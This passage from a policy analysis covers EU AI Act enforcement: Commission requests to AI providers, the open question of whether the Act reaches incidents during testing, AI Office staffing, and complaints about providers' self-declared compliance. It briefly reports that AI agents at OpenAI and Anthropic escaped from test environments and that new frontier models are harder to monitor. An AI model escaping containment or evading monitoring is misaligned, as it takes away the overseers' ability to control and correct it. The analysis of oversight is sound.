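No public account names Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral or Aleph Alpha as having received a request. At first the Commission didn't name any recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies she didn't identify had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

This is weak evidence that the later adopters escaped scrutiny. In August, Euractiv asked Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the Commission had contacted them, and none answered immediately. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. So at least one European company got a request, though perhaps only about copyright.

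Mistral could plausibly have been in the safety set. Large 4 was trained for two months before its preview on 6 October, which implies that training began around the beginning of August. The Commission expects companies to give notice once they know that a model will cross the threshold, so the AI Office may have known about Large 4 before it sent its letters. If Mistral didn't give notice, the AI Office would have had less reason to include Mistral, because its newest released flagship was Large 3, which Mistral classifies as an ordinary general-purpose model.

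Even if a company were confirmed to be absent from the list, the reason would be unclear. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't asked some providers because it had already been in very close dialogue with them. A later adopter that received no letter may have been cooperating well or may have had no model that interested the AI Office.

### The questions about the hacks

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some of the better public evidence of companies acting consistently with the safety chapter's duty to report serious incidents. It is only modest evidence that the Code influenced them, because the Act also imposes that duty and the incidents were serious enough that both companies might have told the Commission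 anyway.

The Commission then asked for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to a November press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had said of GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the hacks to October, so the November report may describe the same letters or a second round.

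Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies, the first under these rules, before the end of 2026 or in January. The Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

According to Borak and Soares, Meta and Google have also had incidents, but no report names either company as a target of these further questions. The two companies that face possible proceedings are both signatories with mature policies. Evidently, neither signing the Code nor having a detailed framework has protected them from scrutiny.

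It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as the first test of the rules, because the models were escaping from tests and the Act exempts some research. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current law doesn't apply to research, testing or development at all. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it applies from the testing phase onward if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources describe a narrower way the Act could apply, which treats the breaches as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

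If the Commission's reading holds, a leading lab will have to treat its own test environments as open to regulatory inspection, which demands more than adding a section to a policy. Otherwise, the Code will hardly apply to the most serious incidents so far.

Staffing may limit the AI Office whichever reading is right. It had about 140 employees, including 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while The New Indian Express puts the total at around 125. Access to models is also a problem, as the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

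### The complaint about self-declaration

In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, and for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

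They complain that the system's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they call on the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about compute use and evaluation results.

The Commission has made no known public reply to the letter, which wasn't addressed to it. Regnier had earlier called the rules "fully fit for purpose". The Commission also pointed out that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but Regnier declined to give details. This answers the charge that companies ignore the regulator but not the letter's point, because a company can hand over a great deal of information that nobody can check.

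The gap probably matters more for later adopters than for the leading labs, at least for compute. Nobody doubts that OpenAI's best model is above 10^25 FLOP. But suppose a company used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and underestimated this by 20%. It would estimate 9.6 × 10^24, conclude that the model wasn't presumed to pose systemic risk, and send the AI Office neither a notification nor a Framework. An honest mistake about how efficiently its chips ran would be enough to cause this error. Amazon and Microsoft have published no compute figures for their own models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are above the threshold.
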